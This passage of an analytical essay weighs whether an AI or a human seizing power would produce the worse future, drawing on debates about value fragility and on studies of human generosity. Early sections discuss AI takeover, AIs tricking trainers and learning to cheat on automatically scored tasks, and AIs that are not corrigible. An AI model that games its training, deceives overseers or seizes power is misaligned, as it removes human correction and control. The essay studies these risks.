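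Davidson doesn't assume this will last. Superhuman AIs might earn rewards by tricking their trainers. Developers are also likely to use more automatically scored tasks, such as games and software projects, which reward different drives. These include making progress minute by minute, avoiding anything the task doesn't strictly need, and disliking being behind schedule. An AI with mainly these drives might waste large parts of the future. Davidson suggests training AIs that write software inside a virtual company, where they would deal with colleagues and customers. Developers would sometimes grade how decently the AIs behaved.

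But he doesn't expect truly alien goals. He argues that the world divides naturally into concepts that both humans and AIs learn, so an AI will care about things people can recognise and probably mostly approve of. Its values might change as it learned more. Someone a thousand years ago might have said that only God was good, a moral view that didn't survive later discoveries. Davidson replies that human values could shift in the same way if humans stayed in charge.

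Davidson's case against humans is largely that they hurt one another out of sadism or revenge, while an AI with alien values would have no such motive. He adds that people are more likely to make catastrophic mistakes, for example by mishandling threats, although a ruler who listened to AI advisers could avoid these. He expects people who seize power to be worse than average, but agrees with Habryka that a ruler who already had everything would have less reason to mistreat others.

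### Judging only those who take over

The values of those who would seize power matter more here than average values, because the average person wouldn't seize power and we hope the average AI wouldn't either. Davidson illustrates this with two bell curves, one for human values and one for AI values. The AI curve is centred on better values but is much wider, because we know far less about what future AIs will want. He then marks a threshold on the scale of values, below which a person or AI would seize power.

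Suppose human goodness has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, AI goodness has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, and everyone below −1 takes over. (Zero here is the average human, which has nothing to do with the score of an empty universe.) For a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the average of everything below a cut-off *t* is:

*μ* − *σ* × φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*), where *z* = (*t* − *μ*)/*σ*

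φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the area to its left. For humans *z* is −1, and the average is −0.242/0.159, or about −1.5. For AIs *z* is −0.75, and the average is 0.5 − 2 × 0.301/0.227, or about −2.2. So although the AIs are better than humans on average, the AIs that take over are worse on average than the humans who do.

Davidson then revises this reasoning, saying that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom, and only somewhat on their ultimate goals. Someone with very good goals but no scruples about method might take over, while a nasty person who kept to the rules would not. If an AI seizes power, its developers have clearly failed to make it *corrigible*, meaning willing to accept human control and correction, but they may have done better at giving it good goals.

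We can add this to the example by giving each human and AI a separate score for restraint. Suppose the least restrained 16% of humans and 23% of AIs take over, the same shares as before, and let *r* be the correlation between restraint and goodness. The average goodness of those who take over is then −1.53*r* for humans and 0.5 − 2.66*r* for AIs.

| Correlation (*r*) | Humans who take over | AIs that take over |
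|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | −0.46 | −0.30 |
| 0.6 | −0.92 | −1.09 |
| 1 | −1.53 | −2.16 |

The AIs do better than the humans if the correlation is below about 0.44. The correlation could also differ between the two groups. If it were 0.7 among humans, because ruthless people also tend to be cruel, the AIs would do better as long as theirs was below about 0.59. Nobody knows what the correlation would be for a superintelligence, so the graph can't settle the argument.

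The bell curves also allow an AI's values to be bad without limit, which fits poorly with Davidson's point about spite. Perhaps the worst an indifferent AI would do is leave the universe empty. If that counts as −2 in the original example, the average for AIs that take over rises from −2.2 to about −1.7, close to the −1.5 for humans. But an indifferent AI might do worse. A commenter on Christiano's 2018 post argued that a superintelligence indifferent to suffering might build vast numbers of workers that could feel pain, if pain made them more useful.

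### Unintended goals and extinction

Commenters on an earlier version of Davidson's essay disputed his belief that AIs would end up with recognisable and mostly good goals. One argued that the history of machine learning suggests otherwise, since reinforcement learning routinely produces goals that the trainers never intended. For example, a system meant to identify tumours might learn to identify rulers instead, a failure called *goal misgeneralization*. Another commenter replied that "identify rulers" is a human concept, so the example shows that an AI may not want what we ask for, not that it would want something incomprehensible. The first commenter accepted the criticism but still expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to recognise, which he admitted was only his intuition.

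A recognisable goal can still be worthless. For example, a universe full of rulers would be no better than one full of paperclips. Davidson's argument depends on AIs caring about the right human concepts, which is a much stronger claim than that they will use human concepts. Another commenter thought the essay was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, and expected heavy use of reinforcement learning to make it hard.

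The same critic who brought up misgeneralization also argued that an AI takeover was much more likely to cause extinction than a human one. Almost no competent human wants humanity to die out, whereas many possible AI goals would lead to extinction even if the AI didn't want it. Someone replied that no human has ever had enough power for us to know. Past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, but a Hitler who could replace anyone with a machine might have killed more than 95% of humanity.

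The critic answered that most human desires beyond physical needs are about other people, and that even a tyrant who wants everyone to cower needs other people to exist. His opponent thought AIs could be funnier, braver and more attractive than humans, so an uncaring dictator might prefer their company. The critic suspected that most people would still want humans, and added that a bad regime, unlike extinction, might not be permanent.

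For people alive today, this is a strong reason to prefer the human. It is weaker if the ruler never ages and nobody can remove him, because later recovery is then less likely. A future in which the ruler keeps people alive in order to frighten them is also unacceptable.

### How nice current models are

Davidson's argument starts from the premise that current models are nicer than people. The evidence he and his commenters discussed came mostly from conversations and simple games. One commenter collected several experiments, including one in which GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, compared with 37% for humans. But in another experiment, groups of GPT-4o agents ended up betraying one another, while groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate. The commenter noted that the models had nothing to gain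 or lose, which makes generosity easy.

*Foom & Doom 2* acknowledges that Claude's apparent niceness is some evidence in favour of current language models, but predicts that future AIs will differ because reinforcement learning is more dangerous than learning from text. Davidson's own worry about automatically scored tasks supports this view. If developers rewarded a model only for finishing tasks, and cheating was sometimes the quickest way to finish, the model could learn to cheat while still correctly saying in conversation that cheating is wrong. With enough power, it would be more likely to harm people in the course of finishing its tasks than to torture them out of spite.

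A commenter on the earlier version of Davidson's essay thought that even the niceness of today's chatbots was misleading. In the commenter's view, Claude is a character that an AI plays because its training and instructions call for one, and a cleverly worded request can get the same AI to play nasty characters. The commenter compared the AI to an alien who has landed on Earth and knows that people will kill it unless it is nice. Someone replied that, if this were true, Claude should turn nasty when tricked into believing it ran the world, and asked for evidence that it would. The commenter conceded that the current Claude would probably stay nice, but expected an AI that could really rule the world to be a very different system.

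Another commenter argued that anyone who plays a role in every relevant situation has become the role. That is reasonable for situations a model has already been in, but no model has controlled the world. A model might also stay sincerely nice and still do something appalling. The commenter who distrusted Claude's niceness imagined a superintelligent Claude deciding that the nicest thing to do was to lock people somewhere safe and drug them into eternal bliss.

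## The objection that human values come apart under extreme optimization

Even after years of thought, some people would choose a future in which everyone lives in drugged bliss forever. Others find that future close to the worst they can imagine. Yet the two groups may agree about nearly everything in daily life. Sceptics about amplified human values think such hidden disagreement is typical, and that decent people's values look alike mainly because nobody has had the power to pursue any of them very far.

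### Two measures that agree until someone maximises one

This objection starts from *Goodhart's law*, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways this can happen. The one that bears on human values is *extremal Goodhart*, in which selecting for very high scores on a measure pushes the world into conditions where the measure no longer tracks the goal.

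Sometimes the measure was too simple from the start, as when someone fits a straight line to data from a range too narrow to show the curve, then relies on the line far outside that range. In other cases the world works differently at the extreme. For example, the relationship between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so a rule that is exactly right near the ground fails higher up.

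One person's values can serve as a measure of another's in the same way. Suppose Ann cares only about happiness, while Ben cares about happiness and understanding and thinks each is worthless without the other. Ann scores a life by its happiness, *h*. Ben scores it by √(*h* × *u*), where *u* is understanding.

| Life | *h* | *u* | Ann's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prison, with chronic pain | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
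| A dull job and few friends | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| A good job and a family | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| The best life either has come across | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Permanent bliss in a machine | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

Ann and Ben rank the first four lives identically, and could live together for decades without finding out that they disagree. Then Ann gets a superintelligence and 1,000 units of resources, each of which can produce one unit of happiness or one of understanding. She has nothing against understanding but no reason to produce it, so she puts everything into happiness. Ben scores the result at 0, below life in prison.

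If Ben had got the superintelligence, he would have split the resources equally, and both he and Ann would have scored the result at 500. For Ann, that is half of what she could have had but far better than anything she has known. So she has much less to fear from Ben than he has from her.

### Where moral theories lead

The blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, thinks moral theories are related in much the same way as different measures of strength or happiness. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm seldom has the strongest grip. Similarly, Scandinavian countries rank as the happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotion, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life feels.

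Alexander imagines a child learning the word "happy" from examples. Her parents tell her that a millionaire with a loving family is happy and that a prisoner in constant pain is not. She can't tell from these examples whether happiness means pleasant feelings or satisfaction with one's life. Two children could settle on different answers and still agree on 99.9% of the questions they discuss, differing only on cases like whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica.

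Alexander thinks people learn morality like this too. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all say that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. He jokes that, taken to the limit, utilitarianism would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, and religion would mean spending all our time in giant cubes of semiprecious stone, singing hymns.

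By this point he doubts that strength is the right comparison. People with very strong arms still have a good grip, but a believer would see a universe of euphoric nerve tissue as an abomination rather than a second choice. He prefers to compare values to the San Francisco Bay Area's train map. Several lines share the same track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger on that stretch can take any of them. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

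The comparison works best for people who hold one of these theories in a pure form, and few do. Someone who gives to charity partly out of sympathy, partly for God and partly because it is the rule has no single line to follow to its end. Alexander describes himself as such a person. He wants to follow every line at once, so any future that follows one of them perfectly seems repugnant to him. He takes this as a further difficulty, since he can't say what he would want for the far future, but his repugnance is also a reason to expect that he wouldn't fill the universe with rats on heroin.

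A commenter on the essay proposed a cautious rule for people in this position. Under this rule, people would list the value systems they might hold, scale them to agree roughly on everyday cases, and choose the future whose lowest score under any of those systems is highest. If Ann suspected she might really share Ben's values, she would split her 1,000 units equally, because any other split leaves one of the two scores below 500. The rule doesn't help if a ruler is sure of his values, or if a value is missing from the list because nobody thought of it.

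### When everyone else is a paperclipper

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) asks what happens if we apply the standard argument for fearing AI to people. He starts from the fragility of value. Yudkowsky wrote that mutating an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness would rapidly reduce the value an AI produced from it. The best formal reason Carlsmith can find to believe this is extremal Goodhart.

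Carlsmith reconstructs the argument roughly as follows. Two sets of values may agree across the options people normally choose between, but a superintelligence searches a far larger space of options, where that agreement breaks down. If we know only that a future is the best possible one by slightly wrong values, we know nothing about how good it is by the right ones. We should therefore expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth roughly nothing. Carlsmith says that this argument isn't conclusive, and that someone would have to explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

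The argument can also apply to humans. Yudkowsky's examples of ruined futures include the future without boredom and one in which people enjoy wonderful experiences with no contact with reality. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with either. If they still felt that way after reflection, they would be *paperclippers* from Yudkowsky's point of view, this debate's term for agents who would turn the universe into something worthless.

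People who are alike in almost every respect can still want very different outcomes. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They often think in similar ways and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power one group would seek universal bliss and the other would seek nothingness. Classical utilitarians might even disagree among themselves about exactly how to produce the best pleasure, and each faction would then see the galaxies used by the others as wasted.

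Carlsmith says nobody has defended the convenient hypothesis that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough, and points out that AI pessimists don't extend the same hope to AIs. Soares expects the first smart AIs to have minds full of conflicting parts, so their final goals will depend on accidents in how they resolve the conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that reality corrects a mind's false beliefs but never its goals. Carlsmith observes that human minds are also full of conflicting parts, and that reality doesn't correct human goals either.

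Ordinary selfishness leads to the same problem more quickly. If Bob and Sally are complete egoists, each wants good things only for themselves, so neither would value a universe devoted to the other, however similar their characters are.

Someone who accepts this objection should trust only themselves with the future. But if they read a book, fell in love or even had an upset stomach, their values would never be exactly the same again. By the same reasoning, their later self is a paperclipper too. The only safe dictator would be the person exactly as they were when they accepted the objection, and that version of them no longer exists.

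Carlsmith doesn't believe this conclusion, and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He treats it as a reason to re-examine the premises, including that nearly all sufficiently smart agents seek power, that someone will optimise the future to an extreme, that small differences in values are ruinous under that much optimisation, and that moral reflection has no fixed endpoint. He thinks each is open to question. He expects a great many humans would do far better than paperclips, by not killing everyone and by making the future a nice place to live.

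If it is absurd to fear oneself after a bout of indigestion, then a slight difference in values can't always make the result worthless, whether the values belong to an AI or a person. When a difference is ruinous, something particular about it must make it so. Later that year, Carlsmith's *Value fragility and AI takeover* defined value fragility more mildly, as the tendency of slightly different values to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization. Under this definition, two people's ideal futures could differ importantly and both be good.

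The point also weakens the case for preferring humans to AIs. Some people hope that human rulers would treat others well because their selfish wants would be fully satisfied. Carlsmith asks why engineers couldn't give an AI wants that can be fully satisfied too.

He suggests that the trouble comes largely from imagining any single agent as dictator of the universe. People have never all wanted the same things, and they can live together partly because nobody has absolute power. But he doesn't think dividing power is enough. If staple-maximisers and thumbtack-maximisers shared a world, it would have no dictator, but it would still have nothing good in it unless someone who cared about good things had enough power to protect them.

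### How far a pleasant future can fall short

A future with some value may still have only a small fraction of the value that was possible. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), the Forethought essay that introduced the idea of common-sense utopia, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most of the achievable value lies in a narrow range of futures, and that people could miss this range while getting nearly everything they want for themselves.

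Part of their case is the product model of value, which they illustrate with six factors that score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is a respectable 0.78, but multiplying them gives:

0.94 × 0.98 × 0.03 × 0.89 × 0.99 × 0.87 ≈ 0.021

Raising only the 0.03, to 0.9, brings the product to about 0.64. Random scores also tend to give a low product. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5, but the expected product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures would score below about 0.034.

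The low factor could be one that few people at the time notice. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, and even the victims often didn't see that these were wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse list mistakes that a rich and peaceful civilisation could make, such as treating digital minds as property or banning the most valuable experiences as unnatural.

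It might also be wrong about what makes a life go well. Some philosophers think only conscious experience matters, others add goods such as knowledge and friendship, and others think what matters is getting what one wants. Today these theories support much the same choices, because money, health and education help people on all of them. A civilisation that can design new minds has to choose between the theories, like Ann and Ben. Filling the galaxies with blissful machines that never learn or befriend anyone may waste almost everything if knowledge and friendship matter too, but not doing so may waste almost everything if only experience counts. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to drawing curves that fit a set of points equally well but go in wildly different directions beyond them.

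The product model probably overstates the danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse support the model with the example of someone whose life is going superbly apart from chronic pain or severe depression. They say this person's wellbeing may be much closer to that of an average life than to that of the best lives. That is a large loss, but an average life is worth much more than 2% of an excellent one, so the example fits a model between a sum and a product.

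Their more general argument doesn't depend on multiplication. They call a moral view *easygoing* if a wide range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value, and *fussy* if only a narrow range would. A view on which value grows in proportion to resources is fussy, because even a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would be using only one of about 20 billion reachable galaxies. How people used each galaxy would also matter enormously, because the best experiences may be far better than good ones. Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss his epilepsy brought. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that he would have made the trade, but they take the remark as a sign of how good experiences can be.

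MacAskill and Moorhouse then score common-sense utopia on three illustrative views. It scores 0.0001 on a view with no upper limit on value and 0.8 on each of two views with an upper limit. A future needs a score of at least 0.9 to count as near-best, so common-sense utopia falls short on all three views, although it easily passes as acceptable. Someone who finds the three views equally likely could average the scores to get about 0.53, but MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such averages depend heavily on how different moral views are put on a common scale.

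A future that scores 0.0001 isn't necessarily barren. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one of the co-authors said that even today's world with all its pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could. People might also reach a near-best future even if it is a narrow target. Forethought notes elsewhere that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them. Humanity could reach a near-best future in a similar way if people came to agree on what was best or struck good bargains.

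### When small differences stay small

Someone's values are *bounded* if there is a limit to how good they think a future can be. A modest part of the universe may be enough to get them close to that limit. They could then be almost fully satisfied with a future someone else controls, as long as the ruler leaves them that part and does nothing terrible with the rest.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that most bounded views are fussy as well. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, including any distant aliens, humanity's contribution is so small that the ceiling makes no practical difference. Suppose instead that the ceiling applies only to what humanity adds, and that a common-sense utopia around one star already gets at least halfway to it. If misery counts in the same way, one star's worth of misery gets at least halfway to the worst possible score. So if a civilisation spanned all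 10²² reachable stars and was perfect except for misery around one of them, that misery would still cancel at least half of the civilisation's value.

A less demanding version subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this view is easygoing but find it hard to believe, because it implies that if a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled some larger number of happy galaxies, adding one pleasant solar system would turn the whole from worthless to mostly great.

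These are good objections to bounded views as accounts of what is best, but they matter less to whether a future is acceptable. If the people around one star in 10²² are miserable, almost everyone still has a wonderful life. And if people's hopes for the future are modest, a paradox in those hopes won't make people harder to please.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions the premise that small differences in values are catastrophic. People's values already differ somewhat, and this has not proved catastrophic. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, she says one could just as well call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks human. But systems trained to generate faces almost never leave out the nose.

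Getting the weight of a value slightly wrong can do far less harm than leaving the value out. Suppose that Cara, like Ben, cares about both happiness and understanding, but gives happiness a little more weight and scores lives by *h*^0.6 × *u*^0.4. With 1,000 units, she would put 600 into happiness and 400 into understanding. Ben would score her future at √(600 × 400), or about 490, which is 98% of the best he could have had, whereas he would score Ann's at zero.

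So the danger depends on how many people are like Ann in some way that matters. Some of Carlsmith's friends would give up contact with reality, which suggests that such people aren't very rare. The peaceful record that Grace appeals to is weak evidence about how common they are, because the people in it had limited power and Ann's neighbours would have had no complaints about her either.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay reaches a similar conclusion by considering population growth. If adding people with different values made everyone else worse off, the growth of the world population from 800 million to 8 billion should have been bad for those already here, since each of them ended up with a smaller share of power. The commenter doubts that it was, and thinks growth to 80 billion human-level agents, 90% of them AIs, might not be bad either, unless the AIs were warlike or united against humans.

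This is a good reply to anyone who fears different values as such. But newcomers trade with the people already there and invent things everyone can use, and none of them can overrule the rest. Ben would therefore be better off with a million neighbours like Ann than with Ann as his ruler.

Ann might care about Ben even if she ruled him. If she set aside a tenth of her resources for him to use as he liked, he would split the 100 units equally and score the result at 50. That is only a tenth of the best he could have had, but almost six times better than the best life he had come across before. But Ann would have to care about what Ben wants. If she loved him but cared only about his happiness, she would put him in the machine.

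## How common everyday kindness is

The hope that a secure and very rich ruler would look after other people depends on goodwill being widespread, though it need not be strong. A sceptic can grant that people usually behave kindly and still think they do so mainly out of self-interest, to protect their reputations and in the hope of getting favours back. Psychologists and economists have tried to test this by watching people in family kitchens and street fights, handing in "lost" wallets, and giving people money to share.

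### Passing the knife

Most kind acts are too small for anyone to remember. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues, 2023) examines 41 hours of video of everyday life in homes and villages. The video includes more than 350 people speaking eight languages, among them Lao, Polish, Siwu (from Ghana) and Cha'palaa (from Ecuador). The researchers counted 1,100 moments when someone asked for immediate help or visibly needed it, for example because they wanted a knife or couldn't reach a light switch. These came about once every 2.3 minutes, and more often when people were cooking or doing housework together.

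People helped in 752 (about 79%) of the 950 cases where the researchers could classify the final response, refused in 90 and ignored the request in 108. Relatives were no more likely to help than friends and neighbours. In most of the languages, people usually helped without saying anything, while those who refused normally gave a reason. The clearest cultural difference was that Murrinhpatha speakers in northern Australia ignored requests more often, possibly to cope with constant demands for goods. The habit of helping seems to start early. In *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers*, Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) found that children in different cultures help one another dependably, though in different ways.

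This is good evidence that helping is the default wherever people live side by side. But the help takes only a few seconds, and someone who passes a knife will probably need something passed to them soon. Rossi and colleagues note that people make these decisions repeatedly and in public, with consequences for their reputation. A sceptic could accept every number and say that people cooperate because they need one another, a reason that wouldn't apply to a ruler whose machines did all the work.

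### Lost wallets

How people treat strangers they will never meet again is a better test of kindness. In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) had assistants hand in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each was a transparent card case containing a key, a grocery list and three business cards with a local man's name and email address. Some also held the equivalent of $13.45. The assistants gave each wallet to an employee at a bank, museum, hotel, post office or public office such as a police station, said they had found it around the corner, and left in a hurry. The researchers then waited up to 100 days for the employee to email the owner.

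Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. Adding money raised the rate in 38 of the 40 countries. Rates ranged from 14% to 76% between countries, and differences in national wealth didn't explain most of that variation. The researchers tried a larger sum, $94.15, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, and the rate rose again.

Cohn and colleagues also asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading academic economists to predict the results for the United States, and offered the public a bonus for accuracy.

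| Money in wallet | Reported (US, UK and Poland together) | Public's forecast (US) | Economists' forecast (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

Both groups got the trend wrong. Among the public, 64% expected honesty to fall as the sum rose and only 18% expected it to rise. Their other answers suggest they thought a bigger sum would make people more selfish and less concerned about the owner. This only partly fits Habryka's complaint that people think too badly of others. The public underestimated people's resistance to temptation, but across the three countries, far fewer people than they expected took the trouble to try to return a stranger's wallet when it had no money in it.

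The researchers looked for selfish explanations and found little support for them. Security cameras, other people in the room and stricter lost-property laws made no meaningful difference to the effect of the money, which suggests that fear of getting caught didn't explain it. Employees who reported a wallet generally didn't keep the cash, since more than 98% of the money was still there when the researchers collected a sample of the wallets. People in surveys also didn't expect a larger reward for returning a wallet with more money in it.

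Two other motives fit better. One is concern for the owner. In the same three countries, employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money if it also held a key. The key was useless to them, so the difference must come from thinking about the owner. The other motive is reluctance to see oneself as a thief. Survey respondents said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money, but the key made no reliable difference.

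For amplified values, people's motives for returning a wallet matter more than how often they return it. Optimists need those motives to include concern for the owner. That concern exists but seems fairly weak, since 60% of the employees who received a wallet without money never wrote to the owner, even though he was missing his key. Reluctance to steal is stronger, but it depends on seeing the thing as someone else's. An employee who reads a name on a business card knows whose money it is, but a ruler who believes that the country belongs to him could take a great deal without feeling that he was stealing.

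### Street fights

Helping can also be dangerous. After the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, newspapers reported that 38 people had watched for half an hour without doing anything. Researchers later questioned that story, but it prompted a long series of experiments in which psychologists found that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

*Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, used security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander stepped in during 90.9% of them. Some held an aggressor back or stood between the opponents, while others made calming gestures or comforted the victim. The rate did not differ significantly between the three cities, even though people in Cape Town feel much less safe in public. Earlier estimates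 from police files and from observers in bars ranged from about 11% to 74%, but those methods can miss much of what happens in a chaotic fight.

The nine-in-ten figure describes crowds, however, and a sole ruler is one person. The average conflict had about 16 bystanders, of whom fewer than four stepped in, or roughly 23%. Even that is more than such a high success rate requires. If each of 16 bystanders decided independently and had only a 14% chance of helping, the chance that at least one would help would be

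1 − 0.86¹⁶ ≈ 0.91

Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would intervene by a factor of about 1.1. So a street can be safe even if most people on it would do nothing, because anyone who cares enough is free to act. If one of the 16 held all the power and the other 15 could do nothing without his permission, the victim's safety would depend on whether he was one of the few who cared enough to help.

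The 23% could be too high or too low as a measure of individual kindness. Philpot and colleagues counted everyone except the two original opponents as a bystander, so some of those who helped were probably friends of the people fighting. But someone who stands back because others are already pulling the fighters apart isn't necessarily indifferent.

### Games with a helpless partner

The *dictator game* comes closer to a ruler's situation. An experimenter gives one player some money, and that player decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) reports that in the usual version, more than 60% of people give something and the average gift is about 20% of the money. Since the other player can't retaliate or return the favour, many economists took these gifts as proof that people care about fairness or about the welfare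 of strangers.

List suspected that the game's rules were producing some of the generosity. In the usual game, a player can only give money or keep it all, so keeping it all is the most selfish choice available. He ran four versions with students at the University of Maryland, and in each the dictator began with $10 and the partner with $5. In the standard version, the dictator could give away up to $5. In the second, the dictator could take $1 from the partner, and in the third, up to $5. The fourth also allowed taking up to $5, but both players first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour.

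| Version | Dictators | Share who gave | Average transfer to partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Same, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The option to take a dollar from their partner halved the share of dictators who gave anything. If the students had given in the standard game out of a stable wish for a fairer outcome, adding an option they could ignore shouldn't have mattered. Many of them seem to have wanted to avoid making the most selfish choice available. Once taking was possible, they could keep their $10 and still feel fairly decent. When they could take up to $5, at least half of them took $4.50 or more, leaving their partner with 50 cents or less.

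Nicholas Bardsley had already found something similar when he let dictators give up to seven units or take up to two. Christoph Engel's large 2011 review of dictator games seemed to contradict both experiments, because he found no significant effect of an option to take. But according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of replications, Zhang and Ortmann rechecked the review in 2014. They confirmed most of its results but found that the option does reduce giving by a meaningful amount.

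Among students who had earned their money, 66% neither gave nor took anything, and only 13 of 47 took. So most left their partner's wages alone, even though nobody could stop them, but didn't feel they owed a gift. A ruler with the same restraint would let people keep what they had earned, but hardly anyone would be earning anything in a world where machines do the work. New wealth would look more like the experimenter's free $5, which the students were quick to take.

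People also give less when they can avoid finding out how their choice affects the other player. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber used a dictator game with only two options and let some players leave the link between their choice and the outcome uncertain, either to themselves or to the person it affected. Those players were significantly less generous. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment with the same title, repeated the part in which players could click a button, for free, to learn how each option would affect the other person. They used a double-blind procedure to give players less reason to perform for the experimenter. Many players still chose not to know, and fair choices again became rarer.

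This weakens one of the easiest ways a ruler could turn out to be kind, which is to ask his superintelligence how to improve people's lives and follow its advice. Asking would be easy, but so was clicking the button. A ruler who suspected the answer would be inconvenient might never ask, and could go on thinking of himself as a good man. A superintelligence that volunteered the answer would prevent this, unless he had told it not to.

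### When nobody knows it is an experiment

People in a laboratory know that a researcher is studying them, and a player who can do nothing except give may guess what the researcher is interested in. In *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, Winking and Mizer (2013) tried to remove this influence by running a dictator game in Las Vegas on people who didn't know they were playing. One man working for the researchers stood near a bus stop, talking on the phone. A second walked up to someone waiting there alone, said he was late for a ride to the airport, and handed over $20 in casino chips he no longer had time to use. In one version, he added that the person could split the chips with "that guy", the man on the phone, however they liked.

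None of the 60 people in these two versions gave the man on the phone any chips. People gave only in a third version, in which the researchers told them that it was a study. The researchers also handed them one envelope marked KEEP and another marked GIVE, according to the procedure quoted in *are all dictator game results artifacts*.

Taken at face value, this means that all the generosity in dictator games comes from people knowing they are in a study. Guido Biele, commenting on Decision Science News, thought that conclusion was too strong. In a laboratory, the other player has also turned up to take part and has an obvious claim to a share. The man at the bus stop was a random stranger on the phone, and in one version nobody mentioned him, so walking up to him and giving him chips would have been odd as well as generous.

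Stoop (2012), in *From the Lab to the Field*, got the opposite result. He delivered envelopes of cash to people who were not the intended recipients, and many of them passed the envelopes on. They too did not know they were in an experiment.

Ownership may explain why the two results differ. The envelopes and wallets belonged to someone else, while nobody else had a claim to the casino chips. List's students likewise left their partners' wages alone much more often than money the experimenter had just handed out. People who think nobody is studying them seem fairly reliable about respecting other people's property, but much less reliable about sharing a windfall. An acceptable future under a single ruler would need some of both, because most of the resources he controlled would never have belonged to anyone.

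Giving also seems to depend on whether the recipient feels real to the giver. List notes that giving is close to zero in some anonymous games with neutral instructions, and that it rises substantially when givers learn something about the recipient. A ruler could know the people around him in this way, but he could not know billions of strangers.

### Larger sums

Most of these experiments involved less money than a restaurant meal costs, but people can also be generous with much larger sums. *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (2023) describes an experiment in which a wealthy couple gave $10,000 each to 200 people in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, with almost no conditions. The recipients spent over $6,400 on average in ways that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 in donations to charity. The researchers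 had told half of them to post about their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private. They had predicted that the first group would be more generous, but the two groups gave about the same amount.

The $6,400 is less impressive than it sounds because spending on others included taking friends out to dinner, as Elizabeth Dunn, one of the psychologists who ran the study, explains in TED's *How much happiness can 2 million USD buy?* (2024). Charitable donations are a stricter measure, and 17% of a windfall is still a lot, especially since the money roughly doubled a year's income for recipients in the poorer countries. But the recipients weren't a random sample. They had answered a tweet from Chris Anderson, the head of TED, that invited people to join an unusual experiment and didn't mention money. Dunn also thinks it was probably important that they had just received an extraordinary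 gift themselves. And even the private group had to tell the researchers several times over six months how they had spent the money.

Dunn's work also suggests why people might want to give when reputation isn't at stake. In an earlier experiment, her team gave people on a university campus $5 or $20 and told them to spend it on themselves or on someone else. By evening, those who had spent it on someone else were happier. Dunn adds that people don't always seem to realise this. A ruler who discovered it would have a selfish reason to be generous, but if a small gift were enough to produce the feeling, that reason wouldn't extend to giving much more.

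How giving changes as the sum grows is direct evidence on whether goodwill tapers. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* (2021), 516 people decided what fraction of a lottery prize of 5, 100 or 1,000 euros they would donate, before they knew whether they had won. People donated more money when the prize was larger, but a smaller share of it. At 1,000 euros, about a month's salary for people their age, they still gave roughly 20%. The number who gave half hardly changed across the three prizes.

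A few people gave away the whole prize when it was small, as someone would if their goodwill didn't taper and they already had enough. Nobody did when the prize was 1,000 euros, so the people who gave away 5 euros weren't doing it because they already had all they wanted.

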